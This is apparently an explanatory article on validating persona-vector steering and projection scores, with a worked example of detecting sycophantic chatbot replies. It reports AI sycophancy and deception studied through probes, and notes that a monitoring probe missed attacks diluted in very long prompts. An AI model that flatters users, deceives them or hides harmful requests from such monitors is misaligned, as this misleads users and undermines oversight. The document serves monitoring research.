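Only the second term contains the model's response to steering. Directions for the same trait are usually similar in neighbouring layers. If their cosine were 0.9, the score would rise by 0.9α even if the layer didn't respond. The evidence for the argument therefore has to come from the output.

### When the argument would be valid

Suppose that the strength of the trait in the output, t, depends on the activation in a roughly linear way, t = g·h + constant. The vector g records how much each entry of the activation affects the trait. Steering then has the effect

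change in t = α(g·v̂)

For reading, what matters is the correlation between score and trait over a collection of unsteered texts. If Σ is the covariance of the activations over all these texts, the correlation is

r = v̂ᵀΣg / √((v̂ᵀΣv̂)(gᵀΣg))

The covariance Σ appears only in the formula for reading. If activations varied equally in every direction, Σ would cancel and r would equal the cosine between v̂ and g. A direction that steered strongly for its length would then also read well, and the argument would be valid. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a direction can steer strongly but read poorly, or steer weakly but read well. In this example, activations have two entries and only the first affects the trait, so g = (1, 0).

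| Direction v̂ | Variation over ordinary texts | Effect of steering with α = 1 | Correlation between score and trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Variances 1 and 25, no covariance | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| (0, 1) | Variances 1 and 1, covariance 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |

The direction (0.6, 0.8) steers well, but its score mostly reflects the noisy second entry. The direction (0, 1) has no effect on the output, but its score measures the trait well because its entry rises and falls with the entry that does affect the output. Similarly, pressing a car's accelerator makes the car go faster, but the pedal's position is a poor measure of speed on a hilly road. The speedometer needle measures speed well, but turning it by hand doesn't make the car go faster.

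A direction can steer a model even if its projection score is a poor measure of the trait. For example, the difference of means that Sadeghi and Becker computed in Gemma steered the model but hardly separated true answers from false ones.

### Random and shuffled directions

Successful steering is still some evidence that the score measures the trait, because most directions don't steer a model towards it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked this while tracing persona vectors through the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. They steered with vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour, and a judge rated the output from 0 to 100. At five snapshots, they repeated the test with two kinds of control direction, using the same layer and strength and three random seeds for each kind.

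The real vector was compared with two kinds of control. One was a random direction. The other was the difference of means recomputed from the real vector's texts after flipping each text's label (trait or no trait) with probability one half. At every snapshot where a real vector could be computed, it changed the trait rating 3 to 10 times as much as the controls did. The real sycophancy vector raised the rating by up to 42.5 points, while the controls lowered it in 8 of 10 cases.

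Successful steering is more informative than a gap in projection scores between the two groups in the contrast set, because a difference-of-means direction produces such a gap even if the labels are random. Random labels don't produce a vector that makes a model sycophantic.

However, shuffled directions still partly reflect the trait. One of the two random groups will contain slightly more texts with the trait, and rescaling the vector to full length magnifies the effect of this imbalance. If the total variance within the original groups equals the squared length of the true difference of means, a shuffled direction typically has a cosine of about 0.45 with the true one, positive or negative. Three seeds are therefore few for estimating an average effect.

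The bigger limitation here is that random directions can steer poorly and still be decent probes. For example, Noël's directions from randomly assigned labels detected test prompts about as well as the published ones. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random unit direction has a typical cosine of 1/√4096 = 1/64 with g, so its steering effect is about 1/64 of the maximum. Its AUROC doesn't fall in the same way, because the gap between two groups' scores and the scatter within each group shrink together. A persona vector can therefore steer much better than random directions but detect the trait hardly any better.

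*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* provides some evidence that vectors that work better for steering also work better as probes. When vectors for the same trait differed between personas, both the steering effects and the probe accuracy differed too. The same factors may often make a vector worse for both uses.

### Different directions that all steer

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions that steer towards the same trait can differ substantially, so successful steering doesn't identify the direction that measures the trait. They computed three vectors for evil, each from a different kind of text about a character: descriptions of what he would do in some situation, dialogues that break off before his next line, and short stories. They tested each vector on all three kinds of text. The table shows how much each vector raised the evil rating, which averaged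 below 2 without steering.

| Vector computed from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Eight of the nine steering effects were statistically significant, and the vector from dialogues wasn't the best one for steering dialogues. Yet the cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5. Recomputing each vector with a different judge gave cosines of 0.93 to 0.99 with the original, so noise from the judge doesn't explain the differences between the vectors. Vectors from the earliest usable snapshots could also steer the finished chat model, although their cosine with the final vectors was only about 0.3.

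Two vectors can steer equally well but rank texts differently, so a steering test can't show which one to use for scoring. For example, the unit vectors (0.7, 0.71, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.71) have a cosine of 0.49, and they steer equally well if only the first entry affects the trait. If two texts have the activations (1, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 0), the trait is stronger in the second. The vector (0.7, 0.71, 0) gives them scores of 2.8 and 1.4, which is the wrong order, while (0.7, 0, 0.71) gives them 0.7 and 1.4, which is the right order. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that steering tests leave this ambiguity in their own vectors, citing a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not identifiable.

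A direction could also do well on this test by making the model talk about the trait rather than express it. One steered continuation in the OLMo experiments discusses whether its narrator is evil, a sociopath or a psychopath, and the judge gave it 81.6 out of 100 for evil. Human raters agreed with the judge on 91% of pairs, but in each pair the judge had rated one text below 20 and the other above 70, so the check shows only that the judge can tell extremes apart.

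### Does better separation predict better steering?

If steering and reading depend on the same thing, steering should work best for the behaviours whose contrast sets separate most clearly. Two studies, which differ in almost every respect, disagree about this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), found that better separation along the steering direction predicts more reliable steering. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no relationship.

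| | Braun | Bas and Novak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Behaviours | 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers | 50 behaviours, from double spacing to Marie Curie |
| Separation | Gap between the groups relative to their spread | Average difference, without regard to spread |
| Success of steering | How reliably steering shifts the choice of answer | Average trait rating of the steered replies |
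| Relationship | Positive | None (correlation −0.045) |

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak's two measures have a correlation of −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24. This rules out a strong positive relationship between them, but both measures have problems.

A raw difference, unlike d′, ignores scatter. The raw length of a difference of means also includes sampling error. With n texts in each group, its expected squared length is

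‖Δμ‖² + 2tr(Σ)/n

where Δμ is now the true difference, Σ is the within-group covariance and tr(Σ) is its summed variance. If the true difference has length 5 and the summed variance is 100, the estimated vector has a typical length of 8.1 with five texts per group and 5.2 with a hundred. Bas and Novak observed this pattern themselves: with more examples, the raw difference shrank but steering improved. Their description of the measure is also inconsistent. They introduce it as a difference between activations, but when they report the correlation, they describe it as a difference between trait ratings. If they used ratings, their result tells us nothing about the geometry.

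This measure of success rates how strongly a behaviour is expressed after steering, not how much steering changed it. If steering raises one behaviour from 85 to 90 and another from 5 to 60, the first gets the higher rating even though it barely changed.

Braun's measure is more relevant to projection scores, because the gap relative to the spread determines the AUROC. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired texts had a high cosine with the resulting vector. So if steering works reliably for a behaviour, its vector probably separates its contrast set better than most vectors separate theirs. This modestly supports the claim that the score detects the behaviour, at least on texts like those in the contrast set. But reliable steering doesn't help to identify the right direction for a given behaviour. Braun compared seven ways of writing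 the prompts and, as with the evil vectors, got clearly different directions that steered about equally well.

### The score keeps rising after the trait has peaked

Bas and Novak also steered each behaviour at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait ratings rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at high strengths. A minority of behaviours, mainly those involving formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

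The projection rises by the same amount with every step in steering strength. Beyond the strength where the trait peaks, a higher projection goes with a weaker trait, so we can't tell from the projection alone how strongly the output expresses the trait. Hewitt's trained direction is a more extreme case because it makes the model do a different task at each of four lengths.

This doesn't prove that projections of ordinary texts are misleading, because strong steering can push activations far beyond the range of any ordinary text, and what happens there may be irrelevant to scoring. But if so, a strong steering effect can't show that the score works on ordinary texts either.

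### When steering fails

Failed steering is no better as evidence that a score doesn't measure the trait. In Bas and Novak's comparison, prompting Llama to imitate public figures such as Alan Turing and Marie Curie gave an average trait rating of 89.1, while steering gave only 51.4. The prompted imitations were evidently good, so a probe could probably distinguish them from ordinary replies easily. Steering seems to fail here because adding one vector doesn't supply the biographical knowledge the imitation needs.

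For personality traits, steering reached 90.8 and prompting 87.9. Both numbers are hard to interpret without the unsteered model's ratings, since that model may already have been friendly and conscientious. The paper also contradicts itself about these traits. It says their ratings peaked lower than those of stock characters such as pirates, but in this comparison stock characters averaged only 67.1 under steering.

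Zeng and colleagues make the starting level part of their audit of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, B is the average rating without steering, and Δ is the average change when they add 2.5 times the persona vector. Both are averages over all the layers they tested. They sort the traits into three classes:

- Natural traits have B ≥ 70 and Δ ≤ 10.
- Steerable traits have B < 70 and Δ ≥ 10, and their ratings tend to rise with steering strength in at least one layer.
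- Intractable traits have B < 70 and Δ ≤ 10, or the method yields no usable vector. This happens, for example, when a model won't produce positive examples, because there is then no trait group to average.

The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order, and the average Δ. For gpt-oss, the counts for general traits add up to 18 because the researchers couldn't compute a vector for one trait.

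| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Average Δ | gpt-oss-20b | Average Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician (e.g. empathy) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General (e.g. sycophancy) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Primary school teacher (e.g. patience) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent (e.g. resourcefulness) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

Steering may barely raise the judge's score for a strongly expressed trait because the scale ends at 100. If a model's replies already average 93 for empathy, even a perfect vector can add only 7 points, so the trait counts as natural however good the vector is. The same vector might still separate empathetic replies from cold ones very well. Subtracting the vector and checking whether empathy falls would be a fairer test, but the researchers didn't do this systematically.

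The classes therefore depend much more on the model's default behaviour than on its vectors. Zeng and colleagues show this with a screening method that doesn't compute any vectors. It labels a trait natural if B is at least 70, intractable if the model won't produce positive examples, and steerable otherwise. Its labels matched the full procedure's for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss.

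The intractable class can also contain vectors that work. Suppose a vector raises the rating by 40 points at one of five layers and has no effect at the other four. Its Δ is 8, which is too low to count as steerable. Δ also compares only the strongest push with no push, so a trait that peaked at a lower strength could look as if it had never responded.

Conversely, a trait can count as steerable for reasons unrelated to its vector, because the audit had no random or shuffled controls. This matters most for traits such as hallucination, since a strong push in almost any direction might make a model less accurate. Hallucination was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen, and the controls on OLMo didn't include it, so they can't rule out this explanation.

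The audit also tested what happens when two vectors act at once. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits ended up more than 20 points below the ratings they had reached when steered alone. Adding 2.5 times the vector for trait b changes the projection onto the direction for trait a by

2.5‖v_b‖cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If they are at right angles, the projection for a is exactly as high as when a is steered alone, yet its rating is much lower. The combined push is longer, however (by a factor of √2 for perpendicular vectors of equal length), so in some of these pairs it may simply have gone past the peak of the inverted U.

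### A truth score that follows the answers without causing them

Steering tests whether adding a direction can change the output. To find out whether the model normally relies on that direction, researchers remove it instead. A common method is

h becomes h − (v̂·h)v̂

after which every text has a projection of zero.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), a forum post, reports such a test with models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When the models took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, they said that 41 to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. Truth probe readings shifted in the same direction. But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%. If the persona raised the share of accepted falsehoods from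 5 to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in that effect would lower the share only to about 57%.

A probe at the position where the model generates its answer was more closely related to the output. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the persona's effect. Such a score can be good for monitoring, even though it has little influence on the behaviour and would fail a causal test.

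Removal tests can also mislead, because a model may carry the same information along several directions. Removing one may then make little difference even if the model normally uses it. Ghosh concludes that another feature, located where the model generates its answer, causes the effect. He is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and the post covers only linear probes.

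It is less clear whether these probes measure truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ask in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* whether role-play changes only a model's output or also what the model internally represents as truthful. If probe readings change with the persona, a lie detector based on them could miss falsehoods that fit the character, because those would also get readings closer to "true". The high correlation with the answers shows that the score follows what the model asserts, which may differ from what is true.

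### Describing risk and taking it

The result of a steering test also depends on which output the researchers look at. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models at the same strength while the models answered two questionnaires about risk and while they performed two tasks in which they could take risks. The researchers computed the steering vector in nine ways, based on instructions for the task, the model's own decisions in it, descriptions of attitudes to risk, and Big Five profiles. Because they used two questionnaires and two tasks, the results don't depend on a single choice of test.

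They found that the directions that change what a model reports about its risk-taking are largely separate from those that change what it does. In the linear picture, the questionnaire has one vector g and the task has another. A direction v̂ can have a large dot product with one and a dot product near zero with the other, so it can pass one steering test and fail the other.

Either test could reasonably be called a test of risk-taking. A researcher who validated a vector on questionnaires might call its projection a risk score, although the vector hardly affects the model's decisions. In most steering tests of persona vectors, a judge rates written answers, which may be closer to a self-description than to a decision with consequences. This difference matters more for traits such as deceptiveness or recklessness in agents, where a model's description of itself can differ from its actions,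 than for sycophancy or rudeness, where the written answer is itself the behaviour.

### What a steering test adds

Suppose a sycophancy vector makes a model clearly more sycophantic, while random and shuffled vectors of the same length don't. The vector is then very likely related to sycophancy, and Braun's results make it somewhat more likely that its score separates sycophantic texts from candid ones. But this steering test provides no direct evidence that the score ranks texts by how sycophantic they are, because it doesn't compare the scores of unsteered texts.

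Steering can provide evidence that the score responds to more than sycophancy. If the steered replies also become longer and more cheerful, the direction may well include length and cheerfulness. But a lack of such side effects doesn't show that the score responds only to sycophancy, because steering reveals only the parts of a direction that affect the output. A part that the later layers ignore produces no side effects but still contributes to the score of every text.

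For this reason, reading and steering need separate tests, even when the same vector is used for both. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) ask whether language models, like people, take different risks after a loss on paper than after a realised one. They test separately how the models' choices respond to prompts, whether a linear readout works on the activations, and whether steering changes the choices.

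## How can a score be checked before anyone relies on it?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on an 8-billion-parameter model, and a team there wants to find sycophantic replies by using projection scores from a persona vector for sycophancy. The team tests the score on 400 replies that weren't used to compute the vector, 100 for each of four system prompts. One prompt asks for flattery, one for warmth and one for candour, and the fourth is the company's ordinary prompt. Every reply answers a different question, because several replies to the same question wouldn't be independent evidence. The team and its numbers are fictitious, but the same calculations apply to real cases.

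### Defining the behaviour

Praising a bad poem, echoing a political opinion and conceding a false fact could all count as sycophancy, and a score for one may miss the others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes separate probes for factual and opinion sycophancy, each with an AUROC above 0.90 on the kind it was trained on. When each probe was tested on the other kind, its AUROC was only 0.06 to 0.07 lower in Gemma 3 12B, but 0.22 to 0.30 lower in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on both kinds did at least as well as the specialised ones, so a contrast set should probably include every kind of sycophancy the score is meant to cover.

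The team defines sycophancy as giving up accuracy to please the user. Under this definition, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so the test texts need plenty of such agreement. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used replies to professors who state a belief that may be false. Honest agreement made up 29% of their non-sycophantic training replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, a difference of means read at the last token had an AUROC of 0.976 on held-out replies and 0.879 on a new subject, arithmetic. They say they didn't test whether the score separates sycophantic from honest agreement.

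Their figures do set a lower limit. If the test sets also contain 29% honest agreement, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = 0.71 × (AUROC against corrections) + 0.29 × (AUROC against honest agreement)

Because the AUROC against corrections can't exceed 1, the AUROC against honest agreement must be at least (0.976 − 0.71)/0.29 = 0.92 on the held-out replies, which is good. For arithmetic, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.58. A score that responded only to agreement would reach 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855 overall, so the 0.879 for arithmetic is weak evidence that the score responds to anything more. The team should report the AUROC against honest agreement separately.

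### Checking the judge against people

A judge model rates all 400 replies from 0 to 100. Two people also rate 100 of them, 25 from each prompt, without seeing the judge's ratings or the projections. The team needs two people to measure how closely people agree with each other, because the judge can't be expected to agree with a person much more closely than that.

People often disagree about how sycophantic a response is. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five raters scored responses from 1 to 5, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge had a kappa of 0.78 with their consolidated ratings, but only 9 of the 73 responses were positive, the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00, and the raters weren't independent of the author. In *PersistBench* (2026), a sycophancy judge matched the human score on 54% of 50 samples and came within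 one point on 84%. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers replies to users who dispute a model's claim. For the outcome of the disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans, so the judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did, but neither level of agreement was very high.

*PERSONA* reports much better agreement. For all ten traits, the scores from each of two judges correlated above 0.87 with the average of three experts' scores. That average is less noisy than one rater's scores. The texts also came from steering at different strengths, so they probably differed a lot, which makes them easier to rank.

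How much the texts differ affects reliability directly:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Over all four prompts, the true strength of sycophancy has a standard deviation of 30, so the judge's reliability is 900/1,000 = 0.90. Within one prompt, that standard deviation is only 12, so the same judge's reliability falls to 144/244 ≈ 0.6. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that erred on 4.72% of its verdicts. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the rated responses differed. The team therefore can't apply a reliability measured in another study, or even in its own pooled data, to a single prompt.

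Running the judge several times reduces random error, which can be large. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a benchmark of chatbot conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond about 20 runs. But repetition doesn't remove bias, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, concludes that it only makes a biased estimate more precise.

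Adding different judges helps less than one might hope, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges.

The human ratings can be used to correct the judge's bias. If the judge's average over all 400 replies is 40, but it rates the 100 replies that people also rated 6 points higher than they do on average, the corrected average is 34. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends such corrections even for judges that agree well with people, because they can still produce many false positives. If the bias differs between prompts, each prompt needs its own correction.

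### Ranking within a prompt

The team now correlates projection and judge scores separately for each prompt, because differences between the prompts could produce a high pooled correlation on their own. To plan the sample size, it uses Fisher's transformation of a correlation r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level, z must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. For r = 0.3, z is 0.31, so

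n = (2.80/0.31)² + 3 ≈ 85

One hundred replies per prompt are therefore enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, but such a correlation accounts for only 9% of the variance. Suppose the team finds 0.48 for its ordinary prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.62. If both measures are normally distributed, the projection puts two random replies in the judge's order with probability

½ + arcsin(0.48)/π ≈ 0.66

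A coin would manage 0.50, so the score has some value for sorting replies but often gets a particular pair wrong.

### Several framings and a correction for noise

A single wording of the contrast prompts can give an idiosyncratic direction, so the team writes ten pairs of opposite prompts and computes a direction from each. Within the ordinary prompt, the scores from any two directions correlate at 0.45 on average. If the team averages the directions in two separate sets of five, the two resulting scores should correlate at

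5 × 0.45 / (1 + 4 × 0.45) ≈ 0.80

This is the reliability of a score based on five framings, the kind of score the team uses from here on. Scoring the same replies twice with the same vector would have given a much higher figure. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changes in batch size and numerical precision flip fewer than one in a thousand probe verdicts at the prompt. But that figure measures only repeatability, not the effect of the wording.

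If the five-framing score also correlates with the judge at 0.48, noise may be hiding a stronger relationship. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the projection and 0.6 for the judge, a true correlation of 0.7 appears as

0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.48

The team divides the observed correlation by the same square root to recover the true one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this correction and states its main assumption, that the errors of the two measures are independent. If warmth raises both the projection and the judge's rating, the errors aren't independent, and the correction magnifies a correlation that was already too high. The result also depends heavily on the estimated reliabilities. If the judge's reliability were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.85.

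The company should decide whether to use the score based on the correlation corrected only for the judge's errors, which is 0.48/√0.6 = 0.62. Even if the assumptions hold, 0.7 is the wrong figure for this decision because it describes a projection without noise, and the company will be using the noisy one.

Noise also raises the number of replies needed. It would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 to an observed 0.21, which would take about 180 replies per prompt to detect instead of 85.

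### Editing what shouldn't matter

The team next makes 60 replies warmer without changing what they concede, following the idea of Klein's nuisance edits. Suppose clearly sycophantic replies score 4 units higher on average than clearly candid ones, and the added warmth raises scores by 1.2 units, or 30% of that gap. How large a shift is acceptable depends on how the score will be used, and the team should set a limit before seeing the result. It should make similar edits for length and emphatic wording.

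Deleting a single word can also change a probe's score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. It flagged a conversation about someone who had used the emergency exit to pick up a food delivery, but no longer flagged it after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

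For attributes that are hard to edit, such as topic, the team can use regression, which *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends for measures based on text embeddings. Suppose length, warmth and topic together explain 20% of the variance in judge scores within a prompt, and adding the projection raises this to 32%. The projection then explains 12 percentage points of the variance that these attributes don't, compared with 23% (0.48²) on its own.

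### Comparing the score with its rivals

The score has to do better than random directions. To get these, the team shuffles the labels of its contrast set 100 times, recomputes the direction each time, and repeats the whole test, including any choice of layer. If 95 of the shuffled directions have within-prompt correlations below 0.20, a correlation of 0.48 is clearly higher than the method would produce by chance.

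Training a probe on the same data shows whether a better direction was available. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio found almost no difference at the last token, where the AUROC on held-out replies was 0.976 for the difference of means and 0.975 for logistic regression. The choice of tokens mattered more, as both methods did worse when averaging over the reply, probably because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final words. Sycophancy in ordinary replies may be spread over many sentences, so the team should test both the last token and the average.

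The most demanding rival is a language model that reads the text. Two large comparisons gave it a modest advantage:

| Study | Task and measure | Probe | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations detected at 1% false positives | 43% | 55% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Weighted error on requests for cyberattacks | 2.64% | 2.04% |

McKenzie and colleagues' probes used activations from Llama 3.3 70B and had an average AUROC above 0.91 on new datasets. This was similar to the performance of medium-sized language models, with about a millionth of the compute. However, the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets and balanced the two classes, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. As few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting noticeably improved the probes.

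*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that monitor prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe in the table cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, but it was more elaborate than a projection score because it used learned weights and took a maximum over short stretches of text. A plain linear probe averaged over all tokens, which is much closer to the usual projection score, had an error of 6.18%. It missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts because averaging dilutes a few harmful sentences.

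Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result for sycophancy itself in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They prompted a model to write replies that were sycophantic, neutral or the reverse of sycophantic. Linear probes on features from a sparse autoencoder identified the category with up to 98.3% accuracy, compared with 60 to 64% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. But the correct answer was the category the prompt had asked for, and the "neutral" replies were far from neutral, with an average sycophancy score of 6.04 from another judge on a scale from −10 to 10. A judge that called all of these replies sycophantic and made no other mistakes would be 67% accurate, so the labels could explain most of the gap.

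Their ratings also show why a judge may be a poor standard at the extremes. The researchers had the model rewrite the neutral replies three times, each time to be more sycophantic, and the average ratings were 9.70, 9.88 and 9.50. The ratings were already near the top of the scale after the first rewrite, so comparing projection scores with them could not have shown whether the scores ranked the three rewrites sensibly.

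### When a projection is worth having

In the two large comparisons, a language model judge was somewhat more accurate than a probe, so the usual reason to prefer a projection is that it is cheaper. If a judge costs a tenth of a cent per reply, rating ten million replies a day costs $10,000 a day. A projection costs almost nothing if the model has to process the text anyway. To score training data or another company's chatbot, the team would first have to run the text through its own model, which removes much of the saving.

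A projection can also be computed before the model writes a reply. Kramár and colleagues' probes read only the prompt, so they can stop an attack before the model helps with it. A judge can read the prompt too, but it adds delay and expense to every request. To predict sycophancy this way, the team would have to validate scores on prompts against ratings of the replies that follow.

The most interesting test uses text that doesn't show the state. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on pairs of identical answers, where the scenario in the system prompt made one answer honest and the other deceptive. A difference-of-means probe, averaged over the answer, separated the honest answers from the deceptive ones with an AUROC of 0.992. A judge that saw only the answers could do no better than 0.5, but one that also read the scenarios would have had the information to tell them apart. On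 a dataset where the answers differed, the best probe reached only 0.706. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether any safety-critical state is visible only in the activations, and this test doesn't settle it.

### Setting a threshold on fresh data

To use the score as an alarm, the team needs a threshold. Suppose it finds one that catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a balanced test set, 95% of alarms would be right. But if only 1% of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, 10,000 replies contain 100 sycophantic ones, of which the alarm catches 90. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 replies. The share of alarms that are right is

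90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Lowering the false positive rate helps more than catching the last few cases. The probe in the high-stakes study had a 43% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, so 30% of its alarms would be correct at the same prevalence. Raising the detection rate to the language model's 55% would increase that share to 36%.

The projection can still be useful as a filter even if most of the replies it flags are false alarms. Suppose the team sends the 585 flagged replies to a judge that also detects 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 81 correct flags and 25 false alarms remain, so roughly three in four flags are right. The judge reads only 6% of all replies, and the two steps together catch 81% of the sycophantic ones. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent of the projection's. If both wrongly flag warm replies, more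 false alarms will remain. In the Gemini study, sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

The team has to measure these rates on replies that it didn't use to choose the direction, layer or threshold, preferably from later weeks and other kinds of users. Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose their thresholds on benign prompts unrelated to coding and tested them on benign coding prompts. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary replies can estimate a 5% false positive rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but it would contain only about ten sycophantic replies. If the alarm caught nine of them, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 55% to almost 100%. The team therefore needs to collect more sycophantic replies to estimate the detection rate. It also needs to repeat the test whenever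 the company updates the model.

### Matching the checks to the use

A score used only as a rough alarm needs a threshold tested on replies where flattery is about as common as in the chatbot's real traffic. It also needs to be tested on replies edited to vary the irrelevant features common in that traffic, but it doesn't have to rank two flattering replies correctly. Since 15% of the alarms from the team's score are correct, the score would be acceptable for choosing which replies a judge reads next but not for blocking replies automatically.

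If the team wants to rank replies, for example to remove the most sycophantic tenth of a training set, the most important checks are the within-prompt correlation and the agreement between framings. If the score has passed only the alarm test, the team could end up removing the warmest replies rather than the most sycophantic ones.

Comparing models is harder because the sample size is the number of models, not the number of replies. With 25 models, the correlation between average scores and average ratings must be about 0.53 to give an 80% chance of detecting it, however many replies each model writes. The ratings may also be unreliable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three judge models rate the behaviour of 25 models. The average ratings from people and judges correlated at 0.63 for guardedness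 but only 0.25 for deference, and the reliability of the human averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, but the people's at only 0.44. A company that wants to claim its new model is less sycophantic than a competitor's would do better to have people rate replies from both than to compare their projection scores.
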